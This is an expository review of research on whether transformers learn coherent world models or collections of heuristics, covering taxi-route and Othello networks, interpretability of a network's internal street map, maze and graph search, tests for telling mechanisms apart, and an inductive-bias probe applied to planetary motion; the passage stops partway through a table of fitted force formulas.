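To measure compression, the researchers took pairs of equal-length routes to the same state and had the network generate 30 continuations of the first route. A pair passes only if the network accepts all 30 after the second route, and the score is the share of pairs that pass.

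For distinction, they took routes $s_1$ and $s_2$ to different states $q_1$ and $q_2$. Let $\partial L$ be the continuations that are legal from $q_1$ but not from $q_2$, each cut off at the first move where the states differ. Let $\partial M$ be the equivalent set for what the network accepts. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|\partial L \cap (M(s_1)\setminus M(s_2))|}{|\partial L|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|\partial M \cap (L(q_1)\setminus L(q_2))|}{|\partial M|}$$

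Recall is the share of real differences that the network respects, and precision is the share of the network's differences that are real. Vafa and colleagues also applied the tests to two versions of OthelloGPT:

| Network | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi, shortest routes with delays | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
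| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The version of OthelloGPT trained on random games nearly passes, so a trained network can do well on these tests. This result also agrees with the board that probes found inside it. The random-walk taxi network distinguishes states almost perfectly but fails half of the compression tests. Its scores depend heavily on the choice of a 1 per cent threshold. At 0.01 per cent, it scored 0.79 on compression and 0.97 on distinction recall, much closer to the true map's scores. At 0.0001 per cent, compression rose to 0.99, but recall fell to 0.11 because the network then accepted almost anything.

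The tests need only a system's outputs, so Vafa and colleagues also ran a version on commercial language models. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But it scored only 0.21 on compression, because it often accepted a further clue after one set of clues and rejected the same clue after an equivalent set.

### Impossible streets and detours

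Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes, using 6,400 random pairs of start and destination. Their algorithm followed real streets wherever it could. When the network made an illegal move, the algorithm added the false street that made the most of the following moves legal. The resulting maps contained flyovers and streets that left an intersection in one direction but led in another. When the researchers put random errors into correct routes at the same rate, the map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan.

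To test whether this matters in practice, the researchers forced detours by sometimes replacing a network's chosen move with a random legal one. When each move had a 1 per cent chance of being replaced, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99 to 69 per cent. At 10 per cent, it fell to 8 per cent. A typical shortest route has about 38 moves, so at 1 per cent only about a third of rides would include any replacement, and a single detour was apparently enough to ruin most of those.

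MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* (2024) quotes Vafa describing a test like this as closing 1 per cent of the streets. This description understates the failure, because a closed street would affect many rides repeatedly, whereas most of these rides had no detour.

The random-walk network was much more robust. It still produced valid routes 97 per cent of the time when half of its moves were replaced at random, and 74 per cent of the time when three quarters were. When three quarters of its moves were each replaced with the legal move it ranked lowest, 51 per cent of its routes were valid. The two versions of OthelloGPT differed in the same way. With 10 per cent of moves replaced at random, 5 per cent of the championship version's games were valid, compared with 97 per cent of the other version's.

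### The map inside TaxiGPT

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, studied the internal computations of the random-walk network, which they call TaxiGPT. For each intersection $v$, they averaged the residual stream over training examples in which the taxi was there, and subtracted the average over all intersections:

$$u_v = c_v - \bar{c}$$

To read the taxi's position on a new ride, they looked for the intersection whose average activations were closest to the current ones. At layer 18, this gave the right answer at least 90 per cent of the time for 99.6 per cent of intersections.

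To find out whether the network uses this position, they moved the taxi internally. They chose two intersections, $X$ and $T$, that are each one move from the destination but in different directions. The taxi drove to $X$, and they edited the residual stream at layer 11:

$$h' = h + 1.5\,u_T - 1.5\,u_X$$

If the network uses the encoded position, it should now choose the move that leads from $T$ to the destination. It did so in 93 per cent of 200 test cases, compared with 8 per cent when the edit used the vectors of random intersections and none when there was no edit. This is strong evidence that the position code controls the next move.

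A map must also show how streets connect the intersections. An intersection's vector alone was enough to recover the exact set of legal moves there in 99.4 per cent of cases. Connections between intersections were somewhat harder to find. Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection's vector, gave the network a move, and checked which other intersection's vector grew most. It was the correct neighbour for 76.6 per cent of streets. A linear probe that predicted the next intersection was right in 89.2 per cent of cases at intersections left out of its training. The probe shows that information about the connections is present in the network, and the insertion test shows that the network carries out many of the transitions itself.

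This map has to be a large collection of local facts, because no short rule generates Manhattan's irregular streets the way the rules of Othello generate every legal move. The collection is more than a list because the network uses one code for position throughout and updates it as the taxi moves.

The network works out its current position from the positions it encoded for recent moves. When Beckmann and colleagues erased all earlier positions on rides of 27 to 34 moves, the accuracy of reading the current position fell from 99.8 to 14.8 per cent. When they kept the last six, accuracy was 91.7 per cent. Removing the record of the moves themselves had almost no effect, so the network doesn't recompute its position from the start of the ride.

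### A compass for the destination

The map determines which moves are legal but not which of them lead towards the destination. To choose among them, TaxiGPT has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a circle in the residual stream whose angle gives the destination's direction from the current intersection. To find it, they sorted examples into 16 groups by that direction and averaged the activations in each group. They then multiplied each average by the cosine of its group's direction and added up the results to get one axis of a plane, and did the same with the sine to get the other.

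On new rides, the angle in this plane was typically within about 18 degrees of the true direction. When the researchers set the compass to a chosen direction, the taxi went that way, again with a typical error of 18 degrees. When they removed the compass, at least 99.5 per cent of moves were still legal, but the share of rides that arrived fell from 94 to 23 per cent for destinations 18 to 32 moves away.

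The compass resembles a heuristic, since heading towards the destination usually helps but can lead to a dead end or the wrong side of a one-way system. TaxiGPT therefore seems to combine a detailed map with a simple rule for choosing among legal moves. The network also has an internal direction that controls how much the taxi wanders. By steering along it, Beckmann and colleagues reduced the average route from 3.72 to 1.26 times the shortest length, though slightly fewer taxis arrived. The network's long routes therefore reflect the random walks it learned from, and don't show that it lacks the information needed for shorter ones.

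### How overlapping intersections cause illegal moves

TaxiGPT stores its map in superposition. Its residual stream has 1,600 dimensions, but 244 of them hold 90 per cent of the variation among more than 4,500 intersection vectors. On average, an intersection's vector is only 48 degrees from its nearest neighbour's.

If the network encodes the true position with strength $w$, a wrong intersection at an angle $\theta$ gets a reading of $w\cos\theta$. The true position leads by

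$$w - w\cos\theta = w(1-\cos\theta)$$

and random variation in the activations can wipe out this lead. In mild failures, $w$ was typically 360 and $\cos\theta$ was 0.65, which gives a lead of 126. The typical noise was 56. A deviation of a little over twice the typical noise is unlikely for any one competitor, but the network has thousands.

Vafa and colleagues drew their maps from rides that make this problem worse. The destination was typically 32 moves away, compared with 9 in the training data. After 60 or more moves, some rides were still at least 20 moves from the destination. Such cases made up 0.1 per cent of the training examples and 5.4 per cent of those used for the maps. The network encodes the current position more weakly in these cases, and they produced 57.4 per cent of the illegal moves. An illegal move occurred in 8.5 per cent of the rides.

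Beckmann and colleagues sorted most of these moves into four types, then removed the noise from the position code to see how much of the probability of illegal moves disappeared:

| Type | Share of illegal moves | What happens | Illegal probability removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fatal slip | 25% | A wrong but partly similar intersection becomes the most active | 80% |
| Silent slip | 24% | The right intersection is the most active, but wrong ones also raise the scores of their own legal moves | 90% |
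| Full corruption | 29% | The most active intersection is unrelated to the true one | 63% |
| Give-up slip | 16% | A signal to stop the ride is active, and the position code is noisy | 74% |

Changes of the same size in random directions had much less effect. Most of the remaining illegal moves were sampled by chance, even though the network gave them very low probability.

These slips might also explain the flyovers. If the taxi is at one intersection but the position code points to another half a mile away, the next few moves will make sense from the second intersection. An algorithm designed to make as many of those moves legal as possible will draw a long false street towards the second intersection, even if the network has stored every real street correctly. Random errors in correct routes wouldn't have this effect, because the moves after each error still follow the true route. This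 explanation would account for the difference between the network's map and the control, but Beckmann and colleagues' findings don't establish it.

Many slips don't lead to an illegal move, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar vectors. The researchers call this affordance packing. In the four-intersection city, it would place B close to C, so a network that confused them would still make a legal next move. In TaxiGPT, 61 per cent of intersections have exactly the same legal moves as the intersection with the most similar vector. The network then often corrects the mistake using the positions stored for recent moves, and it recovers from about two thirds of slips within five moves.

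Earlier work by Vafa and others treated a similar grouping of Othello boards as a sign that a network had learned legal moves instead of the true state. TaxiGPT shows that a network can learn both. Beckmann and colleagues tracked both in a smaller taxi network during training. After 1,500 of 300,000 training steps, the network had learned the exact legal moves at 87 per cent of intersections, but the researchers could reliably read the taxi's position at only 9 per cent. After 10,000 steps, they could read it at 71 per cent. The network seems to sort intersections into types first and then learn to tell individual intersections apart.

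### Does correcting the position repair the routes?

If weak position codes cause the failures, strengthening the codes should reduce them. After every move, Beckmann and colleagues added the vector for the taxi's true intersection at layer 11. This raised the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. When three quarters of moves were replaced by the legal moves the network ranked lowest, adding the vector raised the share of rides that reached the destination from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent. Compression rose from 0.524 to 0.691.

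In the first result, about two thirds of the failures disappeared, which is good evidence for the explanation. The other two results are less impressive. More than a quarter of detour rides failed even when the right position was supplied from outside at every step. Position errors are therefore an important cause of those failures, but the experiment doesn't show that they are the only one.

Beckmann and colleagues also question what the compression score measures. In all 146 pairs of routes they examined, the network encoded the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes, including in the 94 pairs that failed. The failures arose later, during the continuations. To test this, they kept the same pairs of 12-move routes and changed only the destination. When the destination was one to four moves away, 98.3 per cent of pairs passed, compared with 16.7 per cent when it was at least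 61 moves away.

A result in the original study supports them. When Vafa and colleagues considered only the next move, the random-walk network scored 100 per cent on compression. The full test is very strict because one rejected move fails the pair, and thirty continuations of 85 moves each, a typical length for the most distant destinations, contain 2,550 moves. If rejections were independent, a rejection rate of about one in 1,400 moves would be enough to lower the score to 16.7 per cent.

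That strictness follows from the theorem, which requires equal states to allow the same continuations of any length. A low score shows that the network's behaviour is inconsistent, but not whether the network confused the two routes at the start or lost its place 50 moves later.

Comparisons between networks fit this reading less well. A smaller network, trained for longer on the same random walks, slips about a third as often as TaxiGPT and has fewer illegal rides, yet its compression score is almost identical (0.523). If the compression score mainly reflected position errors, it should have been better. The smaller network is also more reliable even though its intersection vectors overlap slightly more than TaxiGPT's, so reliability must depend on how strongly and accurately a network encodes the current position as well as on superposition.

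### The networks trained on shortest routes

The original verdict fits the other two taxi networks much better. In the network trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could read the position at least 90 per cent of the time at only 12.7 per cent of intersections. In the one trained with delays, they could do so at 17.1 per cent. When they moved the encoded position, the two networks made the predicted move in 27 and 32 per cent of cases, compared with more than 80 per cent in the networks trained on random walks. They also found it hard to recover legal moves and streets. But both networks have a working compass, with typical errors of 26 and 23 degrees.

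The low percentages partly reflect the method. In the network trained on shortest routes, a linear probe identified the position in 92.3 per cent of cases, similar to the figure Vafa and colleagues had obtained with their own probe, while comparing averages identified it in 53.9 per cent. But the probe's directions were worse than the averages at moving the taxi. Much of the information about position is therefore present, but there is little evidence that the network relies on it as TaxiGPT does. Neither a compass nor such a weak map explains how this network finds the exact shortest route 97 per cent of the time.

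More data alone can't explain TaxiGPT's advantage, because the network trained with delays has the same design and processed about 8.4 billion tokens in training, counting repeats, while TaxiGPT processed 4.7 billion. The kind of route probably matters more. Random walks reach each intersection in many ways and leave it by every exit, so a network that can't keep track of its position will often make mistakes. Good routes use fewer exits, and a network may be able to predict them from the destination and a few simple rules.

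*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast on small grids. Every example used a new four-by-four grid with new names for its squares, so the network had to work out the layout from the walk. In a network trained to continue random walks, a linear probe could read each square's coordinates by the middle layers. Erasing all earlier directions before layer 8 ruined its performance on longer loops, but erasing them from layer 8 onwards did no harm. Networks trained to produce shortest paths depended on those directions through every layer. The training tasks also differed, so the routes may not be the only cause of the contrast.

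Even the random-walk network used a heuristic when it had little information. After two or three steps, it tended to reverse its last move, which is always legal, and its accuracy was 100 per cent. Accuracy fell to 71 per cent at around 11 steps, then rose above 96 per cent after 30, as the bias towards reversing disappeared. The researchers interpret this as a switch from a local rule to a map.

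The training method also affects how well a network navigates. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) found in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that one pass through the random walks, as in the original study, was too little for performance to settle. They trained smaller networks for six passes. With three quarters of moves replaced at random, the standard version produced valid routes 85 per cent of the time. A second version, which also learned to predict its own next internal state from the current state and the next move, did so 95 per cent of the time. Its reconstructed map had only scattered, mostly short false streets.

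*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that, on the same taxi data, training a network to predict several moves at once improved compression but slightly reduced distinction precision. This is presumably because the training made the network represent different places more alike when they had similar futures.

### Can an unreliable map be coherent?

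TaxiGPT has not recovered Manhattan's street map by Vafa and colleagues' definition, because it doesn't accept exactly the legal continuations after every route. Beckmann and colleagues accept that it fails this test but argue that incoherent routes don't imply an incoherent map. They are right about this network. It represents nearly all the intersections, most of the connections between them and its own position, and it uses that position to choose moves. Its computations share this one map even when its outputs are inconsistent with one another.

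TaxiGPT is like a driver who has an accurate map but sometimes loses their place on it, except that the way it stores the map is part of the reason it gets lost. The vectors that make up the map interfere with each other, which makes it harder for the network to keep track of its position, so the map and its use are not fully separate.

How much the unreliability matters depends on what someone wants from the network. A passenger needs legal routes, so tests of behaviour are right for that purpose. Vafa and colleagues had the more ambitious goal of obtaining a map of a city from recorded directions without surveying it. Reading the network's activations doesn't yet achieve this either, because Beckmann and colleagues needed the true street map to locate the taxi in every training example, and they needed those locations to calculate the vector for each intersection.

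## Do maze and graph networks search for a path?

TaxiGPT's routes are all in the same city, so training can store the street map in its weights. Other networks receive a new maze or graph with every input and have to read its layout before they can find a route. Even a network that has the layout may not search it, and could instead take whichever open passage leads roughly towards the target, much as TaxiGPT follows its compass.

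Storing a layout and searching it should produce different activations in a network. A stored layout consists of facts about neighbouring cells, such as whether a passage joins two of them. A search also produces facts about cells several steps apart, such as which ones lead to the target within three moves. These facts should span more steps with each layer, and changing an early result should change the later ones.

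### Mazes written as text

Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, trained transformers on small mazes written as text. The text lists the open connections between cells in random order, such as (4,4) to (4,5), then gives a start and a target. The network writes the route one cell at a time.

On unseen 6×6 mazes, 99.2 per cent of the best network's routes reached the target, but 16.0 per cent went through walls. The network chose the right first step in 86.7 per cent of mazes, compared with 99.2 per cent for a randomly selected step in the middle of the route. Many middle steps have only one way forward, so the network seems better at following passages than at choosing between them.

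Linear probes could still reconstruct most of the maze from the residual stream at a single position, just before the route begins. They worked best at layer 2, so the network gathers the layout early. But Ivanitskiy and colleagues didn't edit this representation, so they couldn't show that the network uses it. Some of their other networks solved mazes well even though linear probes couldn't recover the layout.

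Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, made such edits in two six-layer networks, Stan and Terry, which solved 96.6 and 94.3 per cent of mazes respectively. In the text, a semicolon follows each connection between two cells. Three of the eight attention heads in Stan's first layer, and all four in Terry's, copy those two cells into the semicolon's position. Stan's three heads divide the cells like the squares of a chessboard, with one head for one colour and two for the other. Neighbouring cells always have opposite colours, so together the heads can copy both ends of every connection.

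The researchers trained sparse autoencoders to find out what the first layer stores at the semicolons. These auxiliary networks rebuild activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each connection had a single feature in Terry, while in Stan each had its own feature plus a general one that all connections shared.

Spies and colleagues then added a connection by switching its feature on at every semicolon, or removed one by setting its feature to zero. An edit succeeded if the network followed the right route for the edited maze. Additions worked more often than removals. In Stan, 35 per cent of additions worked and all removals failed. The removals failed because the mazes for that test listed more connections than Stan had seen in training, and Stan can't handle longer texts.

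Terry's design handles longer inputs better, so the difference between adding and removing connections is more informative in Terry. Spies and colleagues suggest that the networks rely more on signs that a passage exists than on signs that it doesn't. Terry might also store another copy of each connection elsewhere, which would survive the removal of one feature.

The successful edits that added connections to Stan's stored layout show that it can find routes through layouts with more connections than it can process as text. Both networks therefore use a stored layout, but the edits don't show how the later layers turn it into a route.

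### Climbing a tree from the goal

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) traced the route-finding itself in a simpler task. Each input lists the edges of a 16-node tree in which each node has at most two children, then names a goal leaf (a node without children) and the root. The network, which has six layers with one attention head each, must write the path from the root to the goal. It got the whole path right for 99.7 per cent of unseen trees.

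On the way down from the root, each fork requires a choice. On the way up from the goal there is none, because every node has only one parent. The network uses this by starting at the goal and climbing one edge per layer, which the researchers call backward chaining. Take a tree with the edges 1→2, 1→3, 2→4, 2→5, 3→6, 6→7, 6→8 and 8→9, and let the goal be 9. To choose the first step from node 1, the network builds this chain at the last position of the input:

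| Layer | What the attention head does | Chain so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Copies in the goal | 9 |
| 2 | Finds the edge 8→9 and adds 8 | 8, 9 |
| 3 | Finds 6→8 and adds 6 | 6, 8, 9 |
| 4 | Finds 3→6 and adds 3 | 3, 6, 8, 9 |
| 5 | Finds 1→3 and adds 1 | 1, 3, 6, 8, 9 |

The path leaves node 1 through node 3, so the network outputs 3. It then repeats the climb to choose the next step.

To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the same height above the goal. The network performed almost as well on paths of up to five edges. A single climb can cover at most five edges because the first layer only prepares the information.

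For longer paths, the network runs several climbs at once. Suppose the tree continues from 9 through 10 to a new goal, 11, which is six edges below the root. After layer 4, the chain at the last position is 8, 9, 10, 11. Positions whose tokens are no longer needed, such as commas, run climbs from other nodes. If one of them started at 8, its chain is now 1, 3, 6, 8. Both chains contain node 8, so the network can join them at the last position and output 3. When the researchers replaced the contents of these extra positions with contents from other trees, the predictions hardly changed for paths of up to five edges but changed considerably for longer ones.

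In the last two layers, the network also uses a heuristic that raises the scores of the current node's non-leaf children. At node 6, this correctly favours 8 over 7. At node 1, it can't separate 2 from 3, since both have children. The heuristic works well on long paths because they leave few nodes for other branches. For example, a 10-edge path uses 11 of the 16 nodes.

This network therefore uses an exact procedure for short paths and partly relies on a heuristic for long ones. It is debatable whether the exact procedure counts as search, because there is only one way up at each step of the climb, so the network never has to compare alternatives.

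### Graphs with several ways back

In a general graph, several edges can lead into the same node, so working backwards also involves choices. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to name the next node on a route through such graphs. They measured difficulty by look-ahead, roughly the number of steps a search must cover before the right next node is certain.

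A six-layer network trained on ordinary random graphs, where the look-ahead is usually one or two, did badly on harder graphs, even at look-aheads that had occurred in its training. Another network was nearly perfect after training on graphs designed to make shortcuts useless and every look-ahead equally common.

The successful networks store a set of reachable nodes at each node's position, and each layer merges sets that overlap. If node 1 leads to 3 and 3 leads to 5, the network records that 1 leads to 5. The range can double with every layer, from one step to two, four and eight. One would expect a search to produce intermediate results like these.

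However, a network trained on look-aheads up to 12 could handle look-aheads of 13 and 14 but nothing higher. It often merged smaller sets than it could have, since training never required it to reach further. Larger graphs also made the task harder to learn. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each graph size. The share that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew, and adding parameters didn't help.

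Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, offer an explanation of why networks may learn a heuristic when they could learn an exact method. Their task is to decide which nodes of a graph are connected by some path. Let $A$ be a table with a positive entry wherever two nodes are neighbours, and for each node paired with itself. Then

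$$(A^k)_{ij} > 0 \iff \text{a path of at most } k \text{ steps joins } i \text{ and } j$$

In the simplified transformer that Ye and colleagues study, each attention layer can multiply three copies of its input, so the first layer can turn $A$ into $A^3$ and the second can turn that into $A^9$. A network with $L$ layers can therefore handle paths of up to $3^L$ steps. They prove that it can't reliably handle longer paths if its weights are nonnegative.

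Ordinary two-layer transformers were right on almost every random 20-node graph but wrong on almost every graph made of two separate ten-node chains. The exact method would have worked on those chains, because no path in them is longer than nine steps. Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to a heuristic that treats two nodes as connected if both have many neighbours. Training graphs with paths longer than $3^L$ reward this heuristic, because the exact method misses the distant pairs. When the researchers removed such graphs from training, the networks learned the exact method.

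A network can sometimes tell whether two nodes in a large graph are connected without a long search. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports that accuracy approached 100 per cent as grid graphs grew, but graphs made of separate chains remained difficult. In a grid, a network can learn to compare the two nodes' vectors, much as a person might compare coordinates.

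### Larger models and written-out steps

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tested whether much larger models search further when they have to answer immediately. The tests used star graphs, in which several branches of equal length leave a central node. The model must name the first node on the branch that ends at the target. The branches look alike from the centre, so local features don't help.

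The researchers trained each model on one branch length at a time, except GPT-5.4, which they could test only with examples in the prompt. A small transformer learned to handle branches of three steps, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five, and GPT-5.4 reached seven. These limits are generous because they count any result reliably above chance as a success.

Models trained on five steps could handle up to eight, but models trained directly on six, seven or eight never did better than guessing. So the difficulty is largely in discovering the method. Xu and colleagues think Saparov's networks got further because their training mixed easy and hard graphs, which let the networks learn a short search and gradually extend it.

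When models wrote out the steps from the target back to the centre, they learned to solve 20-step graphs after only 20 training updates. But when Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers to write out a depth-first search, which follows one branch until it ends and then turns back, the networks still struggled as graphs grew. This may be because a star graph has only one way back from the target, whereas a depth-first search requires keeping track of visited nodes and where to turn back.

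In theory, very shallow networks can find paths if they write out their steps. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that one layer is enough for trees if the network first writes the path from the goal to the root and then reverses it. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives a two-layer construction for depth-first search in general graphs. Each further layer doubles the distance the network can check before it moves.

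Training on written steps can also teach a shortcut. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, trained five versions of a four-layer network on problems of three to six steps and tested them on problems of seven to twelve. The version that wrote out its steps did well on the short problems but worst of the five on the long ones. It tended to start with nodes that had few incoming and many outgoing edges, a pattern that often marked the right branch in training.

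The two versions that did best on long problems fed their last internal vector back in as input several times, without writing anything before they answered. In one of these versions, Cheng and Zhang swapped two connections at a chosen distance from the start, which made the other answer correct. They then copied single internal vectors from the altered problem into the original. Vectors from early rounds could change the answer only if the swap was near the start, while vectors from later rounds could change it when the swap was farther away. This is direct evidence of a search that spreads outwards, though only in a small network.

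Commercial reasoning models write long chains of steps before they answer. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, found that o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 solved 99 and 96 per cent of a standard set of graph problems, compared with 75 per cent for GPT-4o. But the average look-ahead in that set is below two. Accuracy dropped abruptly on new graphs with look-aheads of up to 800. It also dropped on long chains without branches, so some errors must come from losing track of a long route rather than choosing the wrong branch. Newer models may stay accurate on longer chains and at greater look-aheads.

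Models can also search explicitly in the text they write. According to *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), multimodal models solve mazes shown as images by turning the image into a text grid, then tracing paths through it and backing up when they hit a wall.

### How much of this is search?

A transformer that answers in one pass can take only a fixed number of steps, so any search it performs has limited depth. There is good evidence that Saparov's networks perform such a search, since their intermediate results spread through the graph layer by layer. Brinkmann's network also follows a general procedure, but its task requires no search when worked backwards. For the maze networks, there is evidence only that they represent the layout, and their routes through walls are evidence against a reliable search.

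Whether a network learns such a procedure or a shortcut depends heavily on its training examples. Random graphs are a poor test because solving them seldom takes many steps, and a network can often succeed by counting neighbours.

For large language models, the evidence comes mostly from their answers. Xu and colleagues tested fine-tuned models on branches longer than those in training, and most of the wrong answers named another node on the correct branch instead of the first one. A model would make this error if it worked back from the target and ran out of layers before reaching the first node, but not if it guessed from the nodes around the centre.

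## Which tests can tell the two accounts apart?

The errors language models make on long star graphs fit a backward search but not guessing. This makes them a signature, meaning a result that one account of a network predicts and a rival account does not.

As Beckmann and colleagues put it, behaviour underdetermines mechanism, so right answers alone can't settle the dispute. A table of answers, a large set of overlapping rules and column addition can all correctly add any two numbers from 0 to 99, so even testing all 10,000 pairs would not tell them apart. Failures are ambiguous too. TaxiGPT's illegal moves suggested that its map was incoherent, until Beckmann and colleagues found a nearly complete map inside the network.

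### Six signatures

Researchers have relied on six kinds of result to decide between the accounts. The table gives what each account predicts in its pure form.

| Test | Bag of heuristics | Unified model or algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Editing one state variable, such as the colour of a disc | Some outputs follow the edit and others don't, because separate rules use separate cues | Every output that depends on the variable changes as the task's rules require |
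| Inputs outside the training distribution | Failure where familiar patterns stop being reliable | Success wherever the task's rules still hold, within the network's limits of size and depth |
| Pattern of errors | Errors cluster where a particular rule misfires | Errors follow the steps of the procedure, such as a search that stops too early |
| Ablating more and more components | Gradual loss, as each component affects only the cases it covers | Sudden loss in all cases once a shared step fails |
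| Reuse of components | Different components for different cases and tasks | The same components throughout |
| Course of learning | Gradual, one group of cases at a time | Abrupt, in all cases at once |

Any of these results can mislead. Edits with consistent effects are good evidence that a network uses a shared state, but weak evidence about how it computes with that state. For example, edits to OthelloGPT's internal board representation reliably change its moves, although many of the neurons that read the board implement separate rules. According to earlier work that Singh and colleagues cite, even a transformer with one layer and one attention head, which is too shallow to carry out a long procedure, represents the board linearly. A failed edit is also ambiguous, because the network may keep a second copy of the variable.

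An exact procedure can fail on unfamiliar inputs if the network lacks the tokens or layers to carry it out, and local rules can succeed if each part of the input looks familiar. The most useful test inputs are therefore within the network's capacity and lead the two accounts to predict different answers. Graphs made of two ten-node chains met both conditions for two-layer transformers, which failed on them as a rule that counts neighbours would.

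Errors are most informative when an account predicts which wrong answer the network will give. GPT-J's sums that are off by exactly 10 fit a periodic code better than a forgotten carry. A network can also compute the right answer and still output a wrong one, as when the last layers of the chess network Leela override a winning sacrifice found by earlier layers.

Ablation mostly measures how much a network's components rely on shared parts. A binary adder can still get most sums right after losing one of its carry rules, so a gradual loss of accuracy doesn't rule out an algorithm. A bag of heuristics can fail suddenly if all its rules read from the same place, as OthelloGPT's rules read from its internal representation of the board.

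Reuse of components is weak evidence for an algorithm if it occurs only where the network reads in numbers or produces answers, because any method needs those stages. The addition neurons that Llama shares between sums, months and hours are better evidence, because they act between those stages. *MetaOthello* (2026) offers a harder test by varying the rules of Othello, so that the same list of moves leads to different boards. If networks learn unified models, a network trained on several variants should use the same components for what the variants have in common. But a lack of reuse within one game is weak evidence against an algorithm, because a network that checks all squares at once may need many copies of the same check.

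Learning can look abrupt because of how researchers measure success. Suppose a task has ten steps that must all be right, and accuracy on each step rises from 80 to 90 to 99 per cent. If errors are independent, accuracy on the whole task rises from about 11 to 35 to 90 per cent. In modular addition, too, the general circuit had been forming gradually long before accuracy jumped.

### The inductive-bias probe

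These tests mostly examine a network on the task it was trained for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Keyon Vafa and three colleagues examined what a network learns when it is trained on a new task. A small dataset is compatible with many generalisations, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some of them. If a network has learned the state of the Othello board, then when it learns a new task, it should treat two games that lead to the same board in the same way.

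For Othello, the procedure has four steps:

1. Give each board a random label, 0 or 1, so that all move sequences leading to the same board share a label.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled sequences.
3. Record the copy's predictions for other sequences.
4. Repeat this with 100 datasets, each with new random labels.

Since the labels are random, the new predictions have no correct answers. What matters is which sequences get the same prediction. Let $m_D(x)$ be the prediction for sequence $x$ after fine-tuning on dataset $D$, and let $\phi(x)$ be the state that $x$ leads to. The two scores are

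$$R = P\big(m_D(x)=m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big)$$
$$S = 1 - P\big(m_D(x)=m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big)$$

$R$ is low if the network splits one state into several, and $S$ is low if it merges different states. The researchers rescaled both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

In a simpler task, an agent starts at the left end of a line of five positions and can move right, move left or stay. "Right, left, right" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2, so a network should always make the same prediction after both. A transformer trained on such walks scored 0.48 for $R$ and 0.68 for $S$, while an LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92. All the networks did worse as the line got longer.

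On Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, although 99.9 per cent of its top choices were legal. The researchers concluded that it doesn't use the board as an inductive bias. But an untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by this measure training on Othello didn't make the network rely more on the board. The training clearly did teach it something useful about the board, because when the researchers fine-tuned both networks to say which colour had more discs, the trained one was right 95.6 per cent of the time and the untrained one 75.4 per cent.

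The researchers also report that networks with higher scores did better on such tasks, but they omit the signs of the correlations. The published figures imply that the correlations with accuracy are negative, about −0.96 for a task on the edge squares. One untrained network, with a very high $S$ and poor accuracy, accounts for much of this negative correlation. The Othello scores are therefore poor evidence about what the trained network has learned.

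### Grouping states by their next moves

The researchers then tested whether networks merge states that permit the same next moves. On the line, positions 2, 3 and 4 all permit every move, and many different Othello boards have the same legal moves. For pairs of boards with the same legal moves, the transformer's $S$ was 0.46, compared with 0.63 for pairs with different ones. $S$ was lower for pairs with the same legal moves in all five kinds of network and in both tasks. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the board itself, incorrect boards often had exactly the right legal moves.

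This result is more convincing than the overall scores because it compares two kinds of pair within the same network. It is evidence that networks generalise as if some different states were the same. They may still be able to tell those states apart, since TaxiGPT gives similar vectors to intersections with the same legal moves and still distinguishes nearly all of them.

### Five laws of gravity

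The best-known experiment with this method concerns planets. Johannes Kepler described their orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also governs other motions:

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and $r$ is the distance between them.

Vafa and his colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. Its inputs were only positions, and its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variance. They then fine-tuned it on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of the planets' masses, positions and velocities. After fine-tuning, it often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar states.

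Next, they fine-tuned it to predict the force on planets in our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the points. Its other predictions were poor. They also fine-tuned it on the size of the force in about 9,000 solar systems and applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the predictions. Five samples of solar systems, which they call galaxies, produced five formulas:

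| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
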